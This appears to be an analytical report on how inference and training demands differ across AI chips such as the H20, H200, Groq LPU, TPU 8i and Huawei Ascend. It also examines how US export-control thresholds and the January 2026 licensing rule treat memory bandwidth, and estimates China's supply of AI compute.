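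A complete request includes both prefill and decode. If one user sends the 7,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer, the H20 loses in prefill most of what it gains in decode, and both chips take about 21 seconds. If the model writes 10,000 tokens instead, the H20 takes about 183 seconds and the H100 about 215. The H20's advantage is therefore largest when a model writes a lot relative to what it reads, as reasoning models do. IFP was right that the H20 is a strong inference chip, but it can be at most about 20% faster than an H100.

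The H100 has been on sale since 2022, and newer general-purpose chips are better than the H20 at both jobs. Nvidia's latest, the Rubin, has a bandwidth of about 20 TB a second, five times the H20's.

### Chips designed for inference

Designers can favour inference by adding bandwidth, or by giving up something that inference needs less. The last column of this table gives the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit for current chips, calculated as before for short texts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A low number means the chip has a lot of bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed.

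| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth, TB per second | Users at which arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB, on the chip | 150 | about 4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 | about 205 |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 | about 295 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | about 295 |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 | about 480 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | about 20 | about 625 |

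The Groq 3 LPU is the most specialised. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to the designs of Groq, a company that made only inference chips, according to Ali and colleagues. An LPU keeps the model's parameters in SRAM instead of HBM. SRAM is built into the processor and is much faster, and Nvidia gives its bandwidth as 150 TB a second. But SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds only half a gigabyte. The 70 GB model needs at least 140 LPUs, and a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters needs eight racks of 256. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* reports a speed of about 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for a rack, or about 1,200 trillion per chip. Each chip reads its memory so fast that arithmetic becomes the limit with only a few users.

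Cerebras, another US company, makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. The chip has 44 GB of SRAM, still too little for the 70 GB model, and needs 23 to 25 kilowatts. Ali and colleagues list Cerebras's own figure of 2,100 tokens a second per user on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 30 to 200 for commercial services that run models of this size on GPUs. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras had to add external memory to their systems when language models outgrew the SRAM.

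A chip for prefill needs fast arithmetic, but its memory can be slower and cheaper than a decode chip's. Nvidia announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, but StorageReview reports that the LPU rack seems to have taken its place in 2026. StorageReview saw little advantage in the CPX over an ordinary Rubin GPU, except perhaps faster attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier text. GPUs are already good at prefill, so Nvidia had more to gain from a chip for decode.

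Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, planned separate chips for prefill and decode. In its September 2025 roadmap, the Ascend 950PR and the Ascend 950DT have the same arithmetic speed but different memory. The PR, intended for prefill and recommendation systems, uses cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second, which makes it slower at decode. The DT, intended for decode and training, has a bandwidth of 4.0 TB a second. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that both chips have a lower TPP than Huawei's existing Ascend 910C and calls this an apparent regression. It is a regression for training, but the DT would be better than the 910C at decode, since IFP's comparison with the H200 implies a bandwidth of about 3.2 TB a second for the 910C.

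Google also divided its latest generation of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, into a training chip, the 8t, and an inference chip, the 8i. According to Tom's Hardware, the 8i is 20% slower at arithmetic than the 8t but has 32% more bandwidth and three times as much SRAM. It also uses a different network, which shortens the path between chips. Google gave up rather little to specialise it, as Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads". In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as coming soon, along with two variants. The 8i Max doubles both the arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of the 8i, and the 8tx is for secure inference and small-scale training.

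### Dividing one request between chips

Since the two phases need different hardware, a provider can run them on different chips:

1. A group of chips with fast arithmetic processes the prompt and builds the key-value cache.
2. The provider's network copies the cache to a second group, which has plenty of bandwidth. For a 7,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model, the cache is about 1.1 GB.
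3. The second group writes the answer, in a batch with those of other users.

Suppose one H100 and two H20s serve users who each send 7,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. If each chip handles whole requests, the H100 can complete about 15 a minute and each H20 about 13, for a total of about 42. The H20s spend nearly three quarters of their time on prefill, while the H100 spends most of its time on decode and has room for only seven conversations. If the H100 instead does all the prefill and the H20s do all the decode, the three chips complete about 100 requests a minute. These figures are theoretical peaks that ignore the time needed to copy caches. But Ali and colleagues cite research systems that could handle two to seven times as many requests within the same time limits after splitting prefill and decode between chips. The H20 is therefore worth more to a company that also has some chips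 with fast arithmetic.

Ali and colleagues count three commercial systems of this kind announced in 2026. Amazon pairs its Trainium3 chips with Cerebras wafers, Intel works with the chip company SambaNova, and Nvidia pairs Rubin GPUs with LPUs. Nvidia's system also splits the decode phase between the two types of chip. According to a description posted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, the GPUs do the prefill and compute attention over the earlier text for each new token, while the LPUs run the layers that hold most of the parameters, including the experts. This keeps the caches in the GPUs' large memory and leaves the LPUs' small memory free for parameters.

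### How sharp is the line between training and inference chips?

Writing rollouts is inference, so chips good at inference are also good at this part of training. Google describes the 8i as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". Nobody is waiting for a rollout, so the developer can use large batches. When answers are short, large batches favour chips with fast arithmetic, but with long reasoning the caches again make memory bandwidth and capacity the limits. The developer can then send the scored rollouts to other chips to adjust the parameters, which is arithmetic-heavy work.

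Inference chips with HBM can also do the rest of training, but more slowly. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s. IFP found evidence that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, although the Tencent instructions it cites cover only fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage. *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are trained on TPUs and also run on them.

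Training and inference chips with HBM differ only in degree, and the makers' labels are a poor guide to the difference. Google sells the TPU 8i for inference, yet its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is almost the same as that of the H100, which companies have used to train many frontier models. Huawei designed the 950DT for both decode and training. The LPU is an exception, because its tiny memory makes it impractical for training a large model, and Nvidia sells it only to work alongside GPUs.

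The clearer technical division is between work that processes many tokens together, such as pre-training and prefill, and decode, which generates tokens one at a time. TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip does pre-training and prefill. To estimate its decode speed, a buyer would need to know the chip's bandwidth and memory size, how many users it will serve, and how long their texts are. Only the bandwidth and memory size are in the chip's specifications.

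## Do the legal limits on chips catch hardware suited to inference?

The limits catch most inference hardware today, but mainly because it is also fast at arithmetic. The control list still sets no limit on a finished AI chip's memory bandwidth, which is why Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025. BIS has since brought memory into other parts of the rules, but only piecemeal, and the rules leave a gap for chips that keep their data in SRAM.

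### How the H20 stayed off the list

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. Nvidia made the H20 by switching off much of the arithmetic hardware in the H100's processor, so the area is still 814 square millimetres and the density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91.

| Limit in 3A090 | The H20 | Result |
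|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier: TPP of at least 4,800 | 2,368 | Less than half the limit |
| Stricter tier: TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.91 | Density too low |
| Second tier: TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density of at least 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.91 | TPP too low by 32 |
| Second tier: TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.91 | Density too low |

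With 300 trillion operations a second instead of 296, the H20 would have had a TPP of 2,400 and fallen into the second tier. Its unused silicon also helped keep it below the density limit, because the density formula divides by the processor's whole area, including the parts that Nvidia switched off. If the processor had been smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same arithmetic speed would have raised the density to 3.2 or more and put the chip on the list.

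None of these calculations includes the H20's 96 GB of memory or its memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, so Nvidia could have doubled both without changing the results. Because BIS had dropped its test for communication between chips, Nvidia could also give the H20 links that run at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the speed of the A800's.

### How memory entered the law

BIS first restricted memory as a product in its own right. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c, using a new measure:

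memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory stack or package in square millimetres

The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, supplies about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 7. BIS noted that every type of HBM then in production was over the limit. Ordinary graphics memory is well below it. A recent GDDR7 chip supplies 128 gigabytes a second from about 170 square millimetres, a density of less than 0.8.

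The HBM controls targeted China's own chip industry. Huawei can design a processor for decode, but the processor needs HBM, most of which comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. BIS covered their products under the foreign direct product rule, but exempted HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing. Samsung therefore needed a licence to sell memory stacks to a Chinese chip designer, while Nvidia could still ship an H20 containing several such stacks.

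A month later HBM appeared again, in a rule about chip factories that BIS published in the Federal Register (2025). A factory cannot easily check a customer's claims about how fast a new chip will run. BIS therefore told factories and packaging companies to presume that any chip made with an advanced process belongs in the stricter tier of 3A090, unless they could show otherwise, for example by showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, BIS raised that limit to 35 billion from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

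The cap on transistors also limits on-chip memory, though BIS probably did not intend this. SRAM normally uses six transistors per bit, so the half gigabyte in Nvidia's LPU takes about 24 billion. Under the basic limit, that leaves only 6 billion for the rest of the chip. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. A Chinese company that wants a foreign factory to make an SRAM-based inference chip therefore faces a serious obstacle, even if the chip has a low TPP.

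Memory bandwidth first became a reason to restrict finished chips from American companies in April 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reports that officials cited the chip's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) and its possible use in supercomputers. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The Commerce Department also restricted AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer needed (NVIDIA, 2025).

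BIS made this demand of particular companies, which it can do without changing the control list, by telling a company directly that a product needs a licence. The thresholds of 3A090 stayed as they were, so other chip designers had no published bandwidth limit to check. They knew only that the H20's 4 terabytes a second had been enough to trigger the licence requirement for Nvidia.

An older US rule restricts supplies for Chinese supercomputers, which it defines as systems capable of 100,000 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within a space of about 1,180 cubic metres. An H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them in one hall reach the limit. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, reports that IFP argued Tencent had "very likely" broken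 this restriction by training a large model on H20s. The definition is poorly suited to inference, though, because it relies on long number formats that language models seldom need. A company can also avoid it by spreading its chips among several buildings, which hinders serving users much less than it hinders training.

### From the H20 to the H200

Within months, in July 2025, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, a reversal that Fortune (2025) describes as part of a trade truce with China. The licence requirement remained, but officials began to grant licences. In August Nvidia told investors that the government expected to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

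On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China and AMD could sell its MI325X there. The legal news service JD Supra reports that the government was to receive a 25% fee in exchange. That fee was legally awkward because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications, and in January 2026 the administration instead put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the new licensing policy requires them to pass through the United States on the way.

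The H200 improves on the H20 much more in arithmetic than in memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, but its bandwidth is only 20% higher. With the 70 GB model from the earlier examples loaded, the H200 has room for about 54 conversations of 8,000 tokens, compared with 20 on the H20.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. The rule removed nothing from the control list, so an exporter still needs a licence for an H200, but BIS now reviews the application case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. BIS counts all the traffic between the processor and its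 DRAM, whether the DRAM is HBM or cheaper graphics memory.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth, GB per second | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No, fails both |

BIS appears to have set the limits with particular products in mind, as with the A100 in 2023. The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit and 8% below the bandwidth limit. The B200, from the generation after the H200, far exceeds both.

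To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be under both the TPP and DRAM bandwidth limits. Going over either one brings back the presumption of denial. The operative text, which amends section 742.6 of the export regulations, offers this review for chips with a TPP "less than 21,000, and" a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500. BIS repeats the "and" in the certification that exporters must provide, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the same interpretation. Commentators have disagreed about whether "and" or "or" joins the two thresholds. Some of the confusion may come from describing how a chip fails the test, which it does if its TPP or its bandwidth is too high.

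The difference between "and" and "or" matters for inference. Suppose Nvidia combined the H200's processor with faster HBM that supplied 8,000 gigabytes a second. For a single user, the new chip could generate up to 114 tokens a second with the 70 GB model, against the H200's 69. Its TPP would still be 15,832, which would be enough to qualify if the rule said "or", but because it says "and", BIS would presume denial on the memory bandwidth alone. The January 2026 rule is therefore the first published US rule in which the memory bandwidth of a finished AI chip can decide how officials treat it.

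#### The sale date and the volume cap

The rule's summary adds that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, on 15 January 2026. The amended regulations themselves contain no such cut-off date, though they require exporters to state how many units they have shipped to American customers. The summary can guide how officials read the regulations, but it does not have the same legal force. An exporter could therefore argue that a newer chip still qualifies for case-by-case review, although BIS could refuse the licence under that review.

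The volume of a chip exported to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the chip's first US delivery to the date of the application. The summary of conditions expresses this cap as a share of the product shipped, while the operative text uses total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. If US customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000.

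Because the cap sets a chip's Chinese allowance at half of its US shipments, the allowance for the H200 will stop growing as American customers move on to newer chips and US shipments level off. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. Read literally, the cap therefore rules out another chip designed like the H20 if it is on the control list and the exporter wants case-by-case review. A weaker chip that stays off the list doesn't need that review.

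#### The other conditions

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The laboratory checks TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of DRAM packaged with the processor. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have limits; exporters report the others, along with peak power consumption.

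According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS's new policy also covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. So do sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. A Chinese company may therefore be able to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but would normally be refused one for the same chips in Malaysia.

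The remaining conditions concern use. The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The exporter must list remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it must promise not to pass on the weights (parameters) of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

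That last promise covers model weights trained on the chips, but not most of what inference produces. A Chinese cloud company could download a model with public weights and run it on H200s for ordinary customers, without moving any weights trained on those chips. It could also generate synthetic data on H200s and train the next model on other hardware. The ban on military users would still apply to both activities, but BIS did not separately limit how much inference the buyer may run or what happens to the text the models generate.

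### A chip with its memory on the processor

Each Nvidia Groq 3 LPU chip performs about 1,230 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,230 × 8 = 9,800, about twice the limit of 4,800 in the stricter tier of 3A090. The list therefore covers the LPU because of its arithmetic speed. The result doesn't depend on the chip's memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, which is its main advantage for decode.

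The LPU meets both technical thresholds for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule. Its TPP is less than half the 21,000 limit. The bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second covers only DRAM, so the LPU's SRAM bandwidth does not count, even though it is 23 times that limit. A GPU with 7,000 gigabytes a second of HBM bandwidth would exceed the limit and not qualify.

The other conditions do more to restrict the LPU. Nvidia announced it in March 2026, after the cut-off date in the rule's summary, but the operative text contains no date that would exclude it. The volume cap would limit sales to China to half of the American total. Groq's first chip is a clearer example because it came out years before the rule. Groq gave its speed as 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 6,000, and its SRAM bandwidth as 80 terabytes a second. The chip is on the control list, but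 neither technical threshold in the January rule would disqualify it from case-by-case review.

Nvidia could also try slowing down the LPU's arithmetic, as it did with the H20. A data-centre chip stays outside 3A090 if its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is below 3.2. At 8 bits, that allows almost 300 trillion operations a second. An LPU cut down to that speed would still read 150 terabytes a second, so it could do two operations for each byte it read, which is exactly what decode for one user requires. In theory, it would generate text for that user as fast as the full LPU. The chip would need an area of about 750 square millimetres to meet the density limit. A smaller chip would need a TPP under 1,600, and would generate text at about two thirds of the speed.

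Such a chip would be expensive to use, because a provider would dedicate at least 140 of them to serving one person very fast with the 70 GB model. That might make sense for an agent's urgent task, but hardly for a popular chatbot.

The April 2025 licence demand might still block a cut-down LPU. Nvidia says the demand covers its chips that match the H20's memory bandwidth, and its description doesn't mention DRAM. Even a cut-down LPU would have over 37 times that bandwidth. If officials read the demand as Nvidia describes it, Nvidia would need a licence for a chip that the published list leaves out. But the demand applies only to Nvidia, so another company could offer a similar product unless it had received its own demand.

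Other SRAM designs are easier to catch. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for its wafer-sized chip, which would be a TPP of 2 million. Even if the chip runs ordinary, dense calculations at only a tenth of that speed, its TPP would still be more than nine times the January limit. The chip's TPP is so high because TPP is calculated for each chip separately, and Cerebras builds one enormous chip where Nvidia uses hundreds of small ones.

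Nvidia has twice denied reports that it plans to sell LPUs in China. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing LPUs for the Chinese market. In August, the news site The Information reported that Nvidia planned to start shipping a version tailored to Chinese customers by the end of the year. Nvidia called the August report incorrect, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026), and said it had no LPU sales in China "today" and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". The statement does not rule out a future application to sell the standard LPU.

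### What the law measures at the end of 2026

BIS changed the rules again in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies. The rule describes the danger as computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. Officials had mentioned deployment before, but here they treat running a model as seriously as training it. None of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the 3A090 chip thresholds, so the October 2023 limits still determine which AI chips are on the list.

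| Property of a chip | Where US rules count it |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | The control list, both the eligibility test and the volume cap of the January 2026 rule, and the remote access rule |
| Bandwidth to DRAM, including HBM | The January 2026 rule, the April 2025 demand to Nvidia, and the control on HBM sold separately |
| Bandwidth to on-chip memory | No published limit, though the demand to Nvidia may cover it |
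| Amount of memory | No limit, but exporters report the packaged DRAM under the January 2026 rule |
| Speed of links to other chips | The demand to Nvidia; exporters also report it under the January 2026 rule |

The legal limits don't cover the amount of memory, which matters more than it may seem. The MI325X has 256 GB, enough to hold the 70 GB model and about 140 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, while an H100 can hold the model and only seven such conversations. If AMD doubled the MI325X's memory and kept the bandwidth the same, the chip would still qualify for case-by-case review.

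The remote access rule has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its threshold for a data centre is a total TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 760 H200s, even though H200s have 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory and can therefore do considerably more inference.

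## How short of inference compute is China?

China has somewhat more than an eighth of the world's AI computing power, counting the chips its companies rent abroad. It is harder to tell whether that is enough to run models on a large scale, because most estimates measure chips by arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how fast models running on them generate answers.

### Four sources of supply

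The most complete count of China's compute is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Aqib Zakaria estimates each source separately. He measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so the result is close to a comparison by total processing performance (TPP).

| Source | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
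| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which make up nearly half of the legal total. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up more than three quarters of the domestic total, and nine smaller designers supply the rest. Zakaria took the domestic numbers largely from company reports and warns that Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speeds.

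Smuggled and rented chips seldom appear in company accounts, so Zakaria estimated them by simulation. Each run draws a random plausible value for every unknown and adds up the result, and many runs together give a range. For rented chips, the inputs include clusters built for Chinese companies in South-East Asia, data centres elsewhere, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The central estimate adds 56% to the compute inside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) finds that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60%.

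The smuggling estimate starts from work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using several kinds of evidence, CNAS reached a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Zakaria adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. That figure rose 30%, from 240,000, after reports that executives of the server maker Supermicro had planned $2.6 billion of illicit sales to Chinese buyers.

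Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000. Customs records also point to large flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

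An official Chinese figure offers a rough check on Zakaria's estimate that the chips inside China equal 1.8 million H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

### Counting memory bandwidth instead

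Zakaria notes that H100-equivalents are better suited to measuring training and that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Correcting for this makes a big difference. China's H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 224,000 H100s, but their memory bandwidth is that of almost 1.8 million:

1,495,000 chips × 4.0 TB per second ÷ 3.35 TB per second ≈ 1,785,000

The other sources change much less. The Ascend 910C has a bandwidth of about 3.2 TB a second and the 910B about half that, so Huawei's 1.25 million chips are equivalent to 700,000 H100s by arithmetic and about 910,000 by bandwidth. A smuggled or rented H200 counts as 1 H100 by arithmetic and 1.4 by bandwidth, while Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 by either measure. Legal imports therefore rank near the bottom by arithmetic but first by bandwidth, almost entirely because of a chip that the United States allowed Nvidia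 to sell until April 2025.

The ranking of new supply barely changes in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year. Nvidia's H200s are the main foreign alternative. Two people quoted in a Reuters story said about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong in November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

| Possible new supply in 2026 | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
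|---|---|---|
| Huawei's expected production | 880,000 | about 1,150,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | about 860,000 |
| Smuggled chips, if the 2025 rate continues | 312,000 | about 300,000 to 450,000 |

Huawei's mix of chips and the H200 both have 1.3 to 1.4 times as much bandwidth relative to arithmetic speed as the H100, so measuring by bandwidth instead of arithmetic raises both by a similar proportion. None of these sources favors bandwidth as heavily as the H20 does. The ranking depends on how many H200s arrive. With 880,000, Nvidia would equal Huawei on arithmetic and lead on bandwidth.

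### Licences granted and chips delivered

The January 2026 rule caps exports of a chip to China at half of its sales to US customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculates that the cap would allow about 890,000 H200s and MI325Xs, based on US sales of a little under two million. IAPS concluded that this many chips would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference compute by more because of the H200's memory.

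The 250% figure depends on a low baseline. If 890,000 H200s are a 250% increase, the baseline is about 360,000 H100-equivalents. That must be a year's new supply, because the same chips would add only about a third to the stock that Zakaria counted. Epoch AI's newer forecast for Huawei alone is 880,000. Against that baseline, the H200s would still increase the year's supply by about 100%.

BIS approved almost as many chips as IAPS expected the cap to allow. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than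 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Deliveries have been far smaller:

- In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.
- In May, about ten Chinese companies had US clearance to buy up to 75,000 each, but none had received any, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.
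- In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that "very few" had reached China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.
- In August, ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, as Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, reported from the Financial Times.
- In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and had then stopped shipping them. This comes from a Reuters story on the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

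The last figure, $2.4 billion, is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it comes to only $4,000 a chip. At a more realistic $30,000 each, it would pay for about 80,000. So most of the chips in Hong Kong are probably not among that quarter's sales. Nvidia or its distributors may still own them, or the two people who described the stockpile may have overstated its size.

The Chinese government is the main reason so few H200s have arrived. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was blocking purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies must keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. That may explain the stockpile in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China but which falls outside Beijing's limits on imports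 to the mainland.

Beijing's limits also differ for training and inference. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. If a Chinese company lacks H200s to run its models in late 2026, that is largely because of its own government's limits.

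### Why China cannot simply make more

Chinese chips have to fill the gap, and the shortage of HBM limits how many Huawei can make. The factories that make the processors seem to have spare capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that Huawei needs at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 a month in 2026.

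Epoch AI built its forecast of 1.5 million Ascends by asking what memory was available for each model:

| Chip | Expected in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory similar to LPDDR, the type in phones, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and another Chinese maker, XMC |
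| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips are 950PRs, which have no HBM. Huawei designed them for prefill, where slow memory matters least. About two thirds of the 750,000 chips suited to decode depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year. The HBM controls therefore limit decode, which the chip thresholds largely do not cover.

The same study helps explain why the new Ascends have a lower TPP than the 910C, which McGuire noted in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but Huawei now relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Larger processors are more likely to contain defects, so Huawei probably shrank the two in each chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres apiece to get more working ones from each wafer.

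Huawei's Ascend 950DT is a respectable chip for decode, with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth at a price Epoch AI assumes is about $20,000. Nvidia's B300 has twice the bandwidth at about twice the price, so the two provide about the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's less mature software probably makes its chips slower in practice than on paper, but for running models, China's shortage of chips is a bigger problem than their quality.

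Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, measured by TPP, and no more than 6% even at the end of its ranges most favourable to Huawei. The gap is wider when Google's TPUs are included. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, more than twice what it expects Huawei to make all year.

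Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in HBM supply will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's total compute, which fits Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. That 1% understates Huawei's capacity for decode, which depends less on arithmetic speed, so the 11-fold gap in memory supply is a better guide there.

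### Signs of a shortage

Prices in the unofficial market are the most direct evidence from 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers were also getting small numbers of H200s through intermediaries.

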